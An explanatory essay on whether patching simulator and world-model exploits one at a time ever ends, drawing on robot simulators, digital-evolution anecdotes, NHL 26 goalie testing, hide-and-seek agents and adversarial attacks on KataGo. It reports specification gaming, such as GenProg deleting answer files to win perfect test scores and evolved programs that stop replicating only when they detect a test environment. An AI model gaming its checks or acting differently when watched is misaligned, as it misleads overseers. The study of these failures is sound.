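# Does patching simulator exploits one at a time ever end?

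## The patching loop and four ways it can end

A simulator is a program that predicts how a system, such as a robot arm or a car in traffic, will respond to a series of actions. Engineers write most simulators by hand from known physics. A world model makes the same kind of prediction but learns to do so from data. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, describe its standard form as a state-transition model, which takes the current state and an action and returns the next state or a run of future states. Simulators and world models are both models in the sense that matters for planning, because they predict what a plan will lead to. A planner is an optimizer that searches for plans that score well or are safe according to the model. The plan may be a fixed list of actions or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation.

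Planners work inside models because trials in the world are slow and damaging. Robot experiments take time, need experts on hand and wear out the equipment (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019, *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*). A model also permits far more trials. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran a planner called the cross-entropy method on several released world models. It draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and draws the next batch around those. It does this for 30 rounds, testing 9,000 sequences in the model before taking a single action.

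Every model contains errors. Designers simplify simulations to keep them tractable, and *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) points out that this leaves blind spots where parts of the real system are missing or oversimplified. A planner can settle on a plan that works only because of such an error. In *World Models* (2018), an agent trained to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. With the model's randomness turned down, its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, and the agent survived 2,086 time steps on average out of a possible 2,100. In the actual game it survived 193, fewer than the 210 of a random policy.

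The usual response to an exploit is to correct the model and search again. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats it as ordinary practice for engineers to collect more real-world data and retrain when the planner exploits an inaccurate model. *World Models* proposes the same cycle for tasks harder than the ones in the paper.

The reference is whatever people judge the model against, which may be the physical world, a written specification or a more detailed system. An exploit is a plan whose good result in the model depends on an error and does not hold in the reference. A patch is a change to the model or its scoring rule that blocks a discovered exploit, and a round is one search followed by one patch. An attacker is a search that a team runs only to find exploits to patch. Optimizer strength is how good a search is at finding high-scoring plans. More tries,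 a better algorithm, more training or more information can increase it. For example, the Doom agent could read the learned model's hidden states, which *World Models* compares to seeing the game engine's memory, and this made exploits easier to find.

### The exploit gap

Write J(plan, X) for the total score a plan earns when X determines what happens. The exploit gap of the planner's chosen plan is

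J(plan, model) − J(plan, reference).

The Doom agent scored 2,086 time steps in the model and 193 in the actual game, a gap of 1,893. Raising the model's randomness, a patch in the sense above, lowered the modelled score to 918 and raised the actual score to 1,092. The gap became −174, meaning the modelled score was now too low.

A planner can choose well even when the gap is large. A model that overrates every plan by five points has a gap of five, but it still ranks the plans correctly, so it never leads the planner to a worse one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by ranking. A model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true dynamics. Comparing the rankings shows whether a better plan was available, whereas the gap measures how much the planner's user loses against the forecast.

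The safety version replaces the score with a verdict of safe or unsafe. An exploit is then a plan that the model certifies as safe but that is unsafe in the reference. Tian and colleagues use nearly the same definition for goals: their "adversarial" plans reach the goal in the model but miss it when executed. The opposite error, rejecting a safe plan, reduces performance but causes no accident.

### Why maximization favours overrated plans

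Even if a model is as likely to overrate any given plan as to underrate it, the plan it ranks highest will tend to be overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) work this out for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation one, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With ten such alternatives the average is about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5, which is one way a stronger search widens the gap between estimated and actual value.

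The effect weakens when the alternatives differ in true value, since a good one then wins on merit. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the article gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The article originally gave 0.22 for the one-unit case, so the effect fades more slowly than the original figure implied.

The expected exploit gap is zero or more whenever the model's value for any fixed plan equals the plan's true value on average and the planner chooses the plan with the highest modelled value. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the highest modelled value is at least as large as the highest of the average values. That highest average is the true value of the best plan, which is at least the true value of the plan the planner chose. Muratore and colleagues prove the first inequality for simulators whose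 physical parameters they draw at random, and call the excess the "simulation optimization bias". The errors of a real simulator need not average out to zero, so the argument is better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

Measurements on learned models show an effect in the same direction. On a task called Wall, where the plan must lead through a door between two rooms, Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan after every search iteration. The plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Clipping the planned actions to the range seen in training helped on Wall, but on a cube-moving task, where few actions had left that range, it didn't change how often the search replaced a working plan with a failing one.

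This does not always happen. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier iteration had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of them lost none. *Dream-MPC* (2026) likewise reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and suggests this is probably because its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

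### Three kinds of error

Some exploits depend on code that departs from its specification. For example, the designers may have meant a wall to be solid, but a bug lets objects through at high speed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, calls such cases "unintended debugging" because the evolving programs uncovered bugs that nobody had known about.

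Dynamics errors are different because the code may run exactly as written and still get the world's motion wrong. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), the task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and the planner often returned plans that sent the ball up through the cup's solid bottom. Bad data can also cause these errors. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the camera frames.

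Finally, the score can reward something other than what the designers wanted, even when every prediction is correct. Lehman and colleagues classify these cases as "misspecified fitness functions". *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an Interconnects newsletter post on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward), gives the example of a boat-racing game that also awards points for tricks, so the agent collects points and never races.

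The reference depends on the kind of error. For code it is the specification, for dynamics the physical world, and for the score the designers' intention, which they may never have written down in full. A plan can be an exploit against one reference but not another. Interconnects contrasts robots, which must leave the simulator, with software agents that do their real work inside the simulation. If such an agent relies on a bug, its plan succeeds in deployment, so the gap against the running program is zero even though the gap against the specification may be large.

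### Six plans

In a small example, a planner chooses among six plans and always picks the one with the highest value in the model. After each pick, someone runs the plan in the reference. If the model was wrong, they set that plan's modelled value to its true value and leave the other five unchanged.

| Plan | Value in the reference | Value in the model at the start | Value in the model after three patches |
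|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The planner first picks B, which has a modelled value of 10 but an actual value of 3. After a patch, it picks C (modelled 9, actual 2), and after another, D (modelled 7, actual 1). After the third patch, A has the highest modelled value, 6, and its actual value is also 6, so the loop stops. The gaps between modelled and actual value were 7, 7, 6 and 0, so the first three would not have shown that the loop was about to end.

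The model still underrates E and F. The planner doesn't pick plans whose estimates are too low, so the loop never checks them. As a result, no one ever tries F, which is worth 8 and is the best of the six plans. The loop can miss overestimates too. Suppose there is a seventh plan, G, which is worth 1 but which the model values at 5. The planner prefers A to G, so this error also stays hidden. It does no harm until A becomes unavailable, and then G ties with F for the model's highest estimate.

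An attacker would do better to look for the policy whose value in the model differs most from its value in the world, in either direction. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) give one player this goal in the game they set up in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. On the six plans, this player would find B, C and D, then F (off by 3), then E (off by 1). Five patches would make the whole model correct, and the planner would choose F. The drawback is that the attacker needs results from trying plans in the reference while it is still searching, and the model was built because such trials are expensive.

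### Four endings

The six-plan loop ends because every error left in the model is an underestimate, so no exploit remains. The loop is certain to end this way if the list of plans is finite and each patch permanently corrects its plan without affecting the others. It then takes at most as many rounds as there are overrated plans. This guarantee is little help for real planners because they have so many possible plans. Plans in the Wall experiments run to 25 actions, so even with only ten settings per action there would be 10^25 of them.

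By the stricter ranking definition the six-plan model is still exploitable, since it puts A above F and the reference puts F above A. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on the set of all stationary policies (those whose rule does not change over time) two models that both distinguish good policies from bad, and do not rank all of them identically, always disagree about some pair. To rule out exploits in that sense, the patches would have to make the model's ranking perfect. With a tolerance the demand becomes reasonable. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let ε be the largest reversal one will accept, and let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities (measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). No reversal larger than ε exists as long as the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that count, is at most

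H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate (δ = 0.0001) increases this only to 101 steps.

A loop can also stop because the search finds nothing within its budget. Suppose a weak planner compares only A, D, E and F. It picks D, the model gets one patch, and the planner then settles on A, which ends the loop. B and C are still in the model at 10 and 9, and a stronger planner would pick B immediately. The log of the weak planner's loop looks the same as the log of a loop with nothing left to find. The Wall result is a measured example, because some problems that the search had solved by iteration 11 became failures when it continued to iteration 30.

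Where plans vary continuously, the gap may shrink towards zero with no last round. If each patch halves the gap, a gap of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1, and there is always another exploit, though after ten halvings the gap is below 0.01. Whether such a loop has ended depends on a tolerance set beforehand. Dann and colleagues prove a result of roughly this shape for their game. If the regret of the player who updates the model (its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight) grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then a bound on the average gap falls towards a limit that depends on how well the best available model can fit. However, the average gap can be small while large exploits keep appearing. If an exploit of size 1 turned up in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the gap were zero in every other round, the average gap over the first 10,000 rounds would be 0.01, yet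 the exploits would never stop or get smaller.

Finally, the gap may never shrink, typically because no setting of the model can match the reference. For example, a simulator might have a single number for floor friction, while the real building has both ice (0.1) and carpet (0.6). If the number is 0.6, the planner finds plans that rely on grip and slide on the ice. If it is patched to 0.1, the planner finds plans that rely on gliding and get stuck on the carpet, so the next patch restores 0.6. Settling on 0.35 overrates both kinds of plan, each by a smaller amount.

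## Patch histories from evolved creatures and robot simulators

Some of the oldest records of the patching loop come from digital evolution, a field that searches for designs by imitating natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm copies a population of candidate designs, changes the copies at random, keeps those that score highest on a fitness function that researchers write, and repeats this for many generations. The algorithm is therefore a planner, and the simulator together with the fitness function is its model. Several of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected describe only the exploit. The seven histories below also include the patch, and most include what the search produced afterwards.

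| Experiment | First exploit | Patch | What came next | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-energy carbon structures (Punch) | Every atom at the same point | Energy model that forbids overlapping atoms | Low-energy results that broke another physical law | The physicists left |
| Jumping creatures (Krcah) | Tall towers that stood still | New score: height of the block that started lowest | Tall creatures that somersaulted without jumping | The account stops here |
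| Filter against faster replication (Ofria) | Organisms that stopped replicating during the test | Test with the same random inputs as normal running | Organisms that passed the test by chance | A different kind of filter worked |
| Walking creatures (Sims) | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Time to settle before scoring starts | No further exploit on record | Closed |
| Swimming and jumping creatures (Sims) | Free energy from integration and collision errors | Repairs to the physics code | Many kinds of movement that obeyed physics | Closed |
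| Soft robots (Cheney and colleagues) | Tiny creatures that vibrated across the ground | More damping, a minimum size and a new time-step rule | No further exploit on record | Closed |
| Program repair (GenProg) | Broken programs that passed the tests | New scores and bans on some behaviour | Further attempts, number not given | Working repairs |

William Punch was helping physicists look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, ideally something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists had checked their energy model carefully, but not on atoms that share a single point, and the search exploited that gap. After the model was patched, the search found another impossible arrangement that the model rated highly. The physicists then ended the collaboration, so it is unknown whether more patches would have been enough.

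Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, at first scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the result was a tower. He then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, so that a motionless tower would earn nothing. Some of the next creatures scored almost ten times better. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top, which kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot into the air. Krcah discovered the trick only by watching the creatures move, because the scores alone looked like success. The patch had changed which height he measured, but creatures could still reach it without jumping.

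Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to keep them from also evolving to replicate faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop replicating when they met those inputs. Ofria gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, which helped but did not stop the rise, because programs now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it still replicated faster afterwards. Finally, Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed,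 in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This changed how the filter worked, whereas his earlier patch had changed only its inputs.

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. On a sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order, so a candidate that always returned an empty list got full marks. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the scoring code gave it and all its rivals perfect scores. When the researchers limited processor time, the search produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that new scores or bans "eventually" worked in all these cases, but don't say how many attempts that took.

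### What the anecdotes leave out

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers involved told their own stories and became co-authors, so the individual facts are probably reliable. But the collection is a poor guide to how often patches fail, because people submit surprising stories, and a second exploit after researchers thought they had fixed the problem is more surprising than a fix that worked. In one less surprising case, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment presented the two in strict alternation, and evolution produced networks that just alternated between eating and not eating. Randomizing the order solved the problem. Most repairs of this kind probably go unreported, since Lehman and colleagues note that researchers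 usually fix the bug and carry on.

Published accounts may also leave out long patching loops, because a team that gives up after ten exploits has little to publish. The carbon story might never have appeared in print if nobody had asked for anecdotes.

Later collections have similar limits. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 anecdotes from many areas of machine learning. Scientists recounted 16 first-hand for the paper, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The authors mostly exclude demonstrations staged to provoke bad behaviour, but they still chose the cases for being surprising. Publicity also affects which cases are collected. According to Interconnects, a thread about a simulated cheetah that exploited its simulator spread widely on Twitter, and the case then entered DeepMind's list of specification-gaming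 examples.

The histories also provide little evidence about the number of rounds. Only the carbon, jumping and replication accounts include a new exploit after a patch, and none includes a third. The loops may have been short, or people may have stopped patching or stopped recording what happened. None of the seven accounts states how long the search ran after the last patch, so "closed" in the table means only that the researchers reported no more strange behaviour. The collection shows that a patch can fail and that a loop can end, but it can't show how often either happens.

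### How simulators produce false forces

The simulators that roboticists use now have bugs much like Sims's and Cheney's. A rigid-body simulator advances in time steps, often of a few milliseconds. In each step it calculates the forces, updates the velocities and positions, and checks for bodies that touch or overlap. Any of these operations can introduce false forces.

Sims first used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant throughout a step. In its simplest form, the method adds energy to a weight bouncing on a spring, multiplying the weight's energy at every step by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is the rate of the bounce in radians per second. With steps of 0.01 s, a slow bounce (ω = 2) gains about 4% in one second, or a hundred steps, which is easy to overlook. A fast bounce (ω = 20) gains 4% in every step and ends the second with about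 50 times its original energy. Shortening the step to 0.001 s reduces the error, but the fast bounce still gains about 49% in a second. Sims's swimmers gained energy from the same kind of error by rapidly twitching small body parts.

Contact errors arise because the simulator checks for collisions only at the end of each step. An object falling at 2 m/s moves 2 cm in 0.01 s, so it can be up to 2 cm inside the floor before the simulator detects the collision. The contact solver, the part of the program that keeps bodies apart, then pushes the object out, which can add energy that no motor supplied. To save computing time, Cheney's simulator took longer steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the creatures to a few cells, their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the corrective push drove them along.

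A solver can also push on bodies that never touched. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a case in PhysX, a widely used physics engine, from an audited test in which a robot places a can in a thin-walled basket. When PhysX computes the distance between two shapes, it treats very small triangles as having no area. In the version they examined, the limit corresponds to about 1.7 square centimetres, and small pieces of a thin wall fall below it. PhysX then reported that the can overlapped the wall by a median of 21.5 mm, although in the cases they traced the can and wall pieces were a median of 15 mm apart. The solver removed the whole overlap in one 4 ms step, which requires a speed of 21.5 mm / 4 ms ≈ 5.4 m/s. In one episode the can went from 0.2 to 22 m/s while the robot was not touching it.

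Other engines remove overlaps more gradually. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in its basket at 300 positions, with no robot present. PhysX threw the can out of the basket in 91% of them. MuJoCo, which treats contact as soft and spreads the correction over several steps, did so in 5%. When they made MuJoCo's contacts respond faster by cutting the time constant from 20 ms to 8 ms, the figure rose to 42%.

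These ejections are accidents, since nobody was searching for them. Most made the robot's controller fail when it would otherwise have succeeded, and the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. Some helped or did no harm, because a can may land back in the basket. A planner trained in the same engine would have a source of free energy available, as Sims's creatures did.

Zhou and colleagues compared repairs on five tasks that involve containers. With the engine as released, LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video along with the robot's actions, succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes, and 12 episodes contained a false ejection. Setting the contact offset, the distance at which the engine starts to prepare for a contact, to 1 mm raised successes to 95 and cut the episodes with false ejections to 6. Replacing the triangle limit with the much smaller one from a later PhysX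 version gave 98 successes and no ejections. Capping the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies made the ejections far slower, but keeping the cap on for whole episodes cut success on a task of placing objects in a basket from 90% to 50%.

The smaller limit fixed one cause. On another benchmark, RoboLab, objects sometimes stick to an open gripper or pass through it for a different reason, and Zhou and colleagues have not fixed that problem. They also have not yet found what causes the false contacts that PhysX reports on RoboDojo when it runs on a graphics processor.

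Simulated motors can also introduce errors, because a simple simulator may apply a command at once when a real motor takes time. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a simulated recording of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in which joint angles trail the commands by 80 ms. A joint turning at 5 radians per second moves about 23 degrees in that time. If a planner assumes instant motors, its plans can depend on corrections that would arrive too late on the robot. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Brooks dealt with overfitting to simulation-only effects and with idealized models of sensors and motors well before the rise of deep learning. On ANYmal, Singh notes, engineers reduce the error with a motor model learned from data.

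### Penalizing the error or varying the simulator

When engineers can't make a simulator's physics exact, they can stop rewarding plans that depend on the error. In *IndustReal* (2023), Tang, Lin and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. Parts in such simulators unavoidably overlap, and a learning agent can exploit this to score well. After every training episode, a program therefore checks 1,000 points on or inside the peg and finds the greatest depth d to which any of them has entered the socket's solid material. It discards the episode if d exceeds 1 mm. Otherwise it multiplies the episode's return by 1 − tanh(d/ε), for a constant ε, so that deeper overlaps earn less.

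The team tested each version of this "simulation-aware policy update" in simulation, over five random seeds with 1,000 trials each. Success never exceeded 40% without the change, with only the discarding rule, or with only the weighting. With both, it was between 84.9% and 87.6%, even when the team counted only insertions with less than 0.5 mm of overlap. The complete system later succeeded in 83% to 99% of 600 real trials, but it included several other new methods, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty covers only overlap, an error that the team already knew about and could measure.

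Muratore and colleagues address errors in physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor delay. Their program draws a set of simulators with different parameter values, trains a candidate policy on them, and then trains several reference policies on other sets. It compares the candidate with each reference policy on that policy's own simulators and computes an upper confidence bound on how much worse the candidate performs. If the bound exceeds a threshold the engineers chose, the loop repeats with more simulators.

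A toy problem gives a numerical value for the simulation optimization bias. The task is to set a catapult so that its passenger flies as low as possible, without knowing whether the catapult is on Mars or Venus. With 30 sampled planets, the bias was about 0.91 m of flight height, and it shrank as the number of samples grew. For real robots the bias is too hard to compute, so the program uses its confidence bound instead. The bound falls on average but can rise from one iteration to the next.

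The team tested the policies on two real machines, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single fixed simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the machines they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Policies trained in varied simulators transferred in most cases. The loop's stopping guarantee applies to simulators drawn from the same range as the training ones, and that range may not include the real machine.

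### Recent robot work with successive fixes

Some newer systems automate the whole round of testing and patching. In *SimEX* (2026), a robot runs a program, and a coding agent then replays it in simulation. If the replay does not reproduce the behaviour that mattered for the outcome, the agent keeps changing the simulator and replaying until it does, and the corrections stay in place for later rounds. The agent judges the match by comparing the recorded traces qualitatively. Each replay checks only the program that the robot has just run, so a simulator can match every past run and still be wrong about the next program.

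*Vid2Sid* (2026) is unusual in reporting error against a fixed number of iterations. Its method adjusts a simulator's parameters until the simulator matches video of a real device, and it reached low error within 5 of 10 iterations on both a robotic finger and a soft tentacle. On the finger, the best error within the 10 iterations averaged 8.6 pixels over three runs. Random search averaged 8.3, so the low iteration count is no evidence that the method beats guessing on that device. The method also has no planner, so the measured error is for ordinary movements, not for plans that exploit the simulator.

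Each round can also change which training settings work best in the next. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that learned to use less power, which simulators predict badly. In each round, the team collected real measurements, trained a model of power use on all the data so far, and updated the policy. Searching for new settings every round worked better than keeping the same ones, because the best weight for the learned model and the best limit on policy changes may shift as that model changes. The team also sometimes restarted from the original policy instead of the latest one.

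A remedy sometimes causes a new fault. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes three kinds of intervention that a team made to get a humanoid robot to dance on stage. One dealt with instability that the team traced to the file that carries the trained policy to the robot. Engineers vary a simulator's settings during training so that the policy tolerates errors, and some of those random variations had ended up in the file. The file passed every syntactic check, and the fault appeared only on the physical robot. The team changed the export process, added an automatic check and wrote a repair that takes seconds. They also added a guard against a second silent failure, in which the file contains no configuration.

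*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper that draws on work with the Apollo humanoid, adds that measurements made to fit one simulator may not carry over to another. A team that has spent months on corrections loses some of that work if it switches simulators, so it has a strong reason not to.

Better predictions don't guarantee better policies either. Singh began with a published learned simulator of the ANYmal D robot in which training produces policies that walk. He made 18 copies and trained each a little further on data from a reference physics model he had built. All 18 then predicted the reference better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. Twenty more training steps at the original learning rate were enough to stop the simulator from producing policies that walked.

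This may be because policy training runs the simulator for 100 steps on its own predictions, so small errors build up. In a separate comparison, Singh found that simulators trained only to predict the next step did better one step ahead but had 2.6 times the error after two seconds. An engineer who checked each correction by its next-step error would have approved all 18 copies before the failures. Dann and colleagues recommend checking instead whether a policy can use a predicted transition to reach an unrealistically high value.

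Singh worked alone, with one robot and one gait on flat ground, and ran no hardware tests. He also lists nine of his own claims that he withdrew. The failing policies may have been exploiting errors in the copies, or may have trained badly in them. He tested whether any check made before training could rank the simulators by the policies they produce, first on 9 simulators and then on 19. Neither of the main tests settled the question.

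## Patch histories from video games and competing agents

Patching is easier to study in games than in robots, because a game's code doesn't have to match a physical system. A robot policy that succeeds in simulation can fail on the real robot for reasons that are slow and costly to trace. A trick that scores points in game testing also scores them in the released game, so it is an exploit only because the designers didn't intend it. After a fix, testers can rerun the same search for exploits on the new code, which takes only some computer time.

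That intention is a vaguer standard than a physical measurement. A goalie in a hockey game is meant to concede some goals, so the score alone doesn't show whether a goal came from a good shot or an exploit. Researchers who turn games into training tasks also add their own scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game so difficult that researchers commonly train agents on its running score, which rewards steps such as killing monsters and collecting gold. As in the boat race, an agent can score highly without playing well.

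A game's patch history can be short, as an older case from Lehman and colleagues' collection shows. In NERO, a 2005 video game, robots evolved while people played, and players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and let them climb straight up the walls. After the team fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. Lehman and colleagues mention no further exploit.

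The other exploit was never patched. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that completes the first level without advancing to the next. The platforms then blink and points accumulate while the agent wanders, which raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. *Back to Basics* (2018), which reported the bug, also reports that the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 runs from different starting conditions. If an exploit works in only 8 of 30 runs, a tester who tries it five times after a repair will see nothing about 21% of the time, even if the repair did nothing.

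### Testing the goalie in NHL 26

Electronic Arts employs playtesters who look for tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalie in its ice hockey games, and they have to look again whenever the goalie changes. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this search on a development version of NHL 26. A reinforcement learning agent controls one skater attacking one goalie, using the actions available on a game controller. It acts only on every fifth frame, and the researchers smooth its stick movements, so it can't rely on superhuman reactions. It earns a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer and taking shots that the game rates as promising. Training ends when the agent reaches a 90% scoring chance or has not improved for 50,000 steps.

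The team first ran this plain learner 20 times from different random starts. Each run took 16 to 152 minutes. Nine ended with a snapshot (a quick shot with little wind-up) from the left of the goal and 11 with a backhand shot from the right, each from much the same position.

The learner keeps returning to these two shots because it searches for the best way to score, and weaker tricks stay hidden as long as the best ones work. Plan C in the six-plan example stayed hidden behind plan B for the same reason. If the developers consider the two shots exploits, they have to improve the goalie before they are likely to see anything else from the plain learner. Twenty runs also give little evidence about what else exists. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a trick, all 20 will miss it about 36% of the time.

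RAID, the method Fuchs and colleagues propose, changes the reward, not the goalie. When an agent finishes training, RAID lets it score 100 goals and records its most common shot type and the average position of the puck at the shot. The next agent starts from scratch and earns nothing for a goal of the same shot type within 2 metres of a recorded position, a distance based on the hockey developers' feedback. RAID records nothing for agents that end with a scoring chance below 10%, since they may only have got stuck. Playtesters can also start with their own list, such as shots the game is meant to reward or known exploits nobody has had time to fix.

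The team ran RAID for 30 rounds from one random start, which took 48 hours, and for 10 rounds from another, which took 14 hours. Each run found the plain learner's two shots and eight others within ten rounds. When the team showed the results of its first trial to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had found in manual sessions lasting hours. The team was using an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked.

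The longer run also suggests that new strategies were becoming harder to find. Each of the first ten rounds produced a strategy above the 10% line, compared with six of the next ten and three of the last ten. The team stopped after round 30 because finding more seemed unlikely in practical time, although that round had produced one. The rate of decline depends partly on what counts as a new strategy. Fuchs and colleagues expect that RAID would have found fewer if it had distinguished strategies by position alone and ignored the type of shot.

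Withholding reward from a shot also differs from repairing the goalie. The goalie still concedes that shot and behaves the same way everywhere else, whereas a repair changes how it moves and could open up shots that used to fail. Fuchs and colleagues do not report repairing the goalie or searching for exploits after a repair. They say that with the plain learner, the next exploit shows up only after a fix. This follows from how the algorithm works, but they did not measure it over successive fixes.

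The exclusion rule also has gaps. One agent learned to shoot from either of two places, depending on where it started. Its average position lay between them, and about a third of its 100 shots were taken from outside the 2-metre circle, so later agents could still earn rewards for the same shots. Some agents found ways to score without shooting at all. The recording code missed these agents at first because it logged a position only when an agent took a shot.

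### Confirming that a goalie repair worked

If a developer changes the goalie to stop the backhand shot and RAID doesn't find the shot when run again, that proves little. Two runs on the same unrepaired goalie already differed, since each found a strategy in its eighth round that the other never found.

Replaying the old agent against the new goalie is no better, because the agent's skill is fitted so closely to the old goalie's behaviour that a slight change can throw it off, even when a person could still score with the same trick. Fuchs and colleagues therefore leave this check to playtesters, who copy the agent's trick by hand to see whether it still works. RAID can produce candidate exploits overnight, but a person decides which ones are exploits and whether a repair has closed them.

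### Hide-and-seek

The goalie in these experiments doesn't learn, but Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained both sides of a contest at once in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. In their simulated hide-and-seek game, the hiders earn a point when all of them are hidden from the seekers and lose one when any of them is seen. The seekers get the opposite reward, and they cannot move for the first 40% of each game. The agents can grab movable boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earn nothing directly for doing so.

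At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned "box surfing", in which they used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

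Box surfing appeared after roughly 270 million games with no new strategy, more than twice as many games as all the earlier stages combined. A developer who decided after 100 million of those games that the agents had no new strategies left would have stopped too early. Baker and colleagues now think the game probably won't produce more than these six stages, but they were wrong when they thought the fourth would be the last.

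Box surfing is the only physics exploit in this sequence. Packt Hub, a site for software developers, lists three others in its summary of OpenAI's announcement. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. In the published game, an agent loses ten points if it goes too far outside an 18-metre square.

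That penalty is the only documented change that resembles a patch. Baker and colleagues describe the finished game without giving a history of repairs, so it is unclear in what order the other exploits appeared or how many rounds of repair there were. They did not patch box surfing, and the hiders' defense against it only partly worked. The hiders' rewards kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

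A variant of the game better shows how little a penalty can change. The hiders had to protect food scattered around the centre, and the researchers expected them to build one large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the opening phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The game already penalized hiders for standing too close to the outer wall after this phase. When the researchers removed the penalty, the trick emerged in half the training time. When they applied it throughout the game, the trick took twice as long to emerge, and the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box. The researchers had not designed these penalties to stop the trick, but the seekers ended up trapped in a corner in all three versions.

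### Successive repairs to a Go program

Go has the longest record of repairs among these cases. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, and improves its choices by searching ahead. It plays at a superhuman level from about 64 "visits", a measure of how much it searches per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent only to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and can run KataGo's network on any position while planning its moves. It is a poor player in general and loses even to amateurs.

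The researchers found an exploit that involves passing and patched the Go program KataGo against it by hand. A newly trained adversary then beat the patched program in a different way. The adversary lures KataGo into building a group of stones in a closed loop, then captures the whole group because KataGo doesn't protect it until it is too late. People can easily learn to see this danger. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

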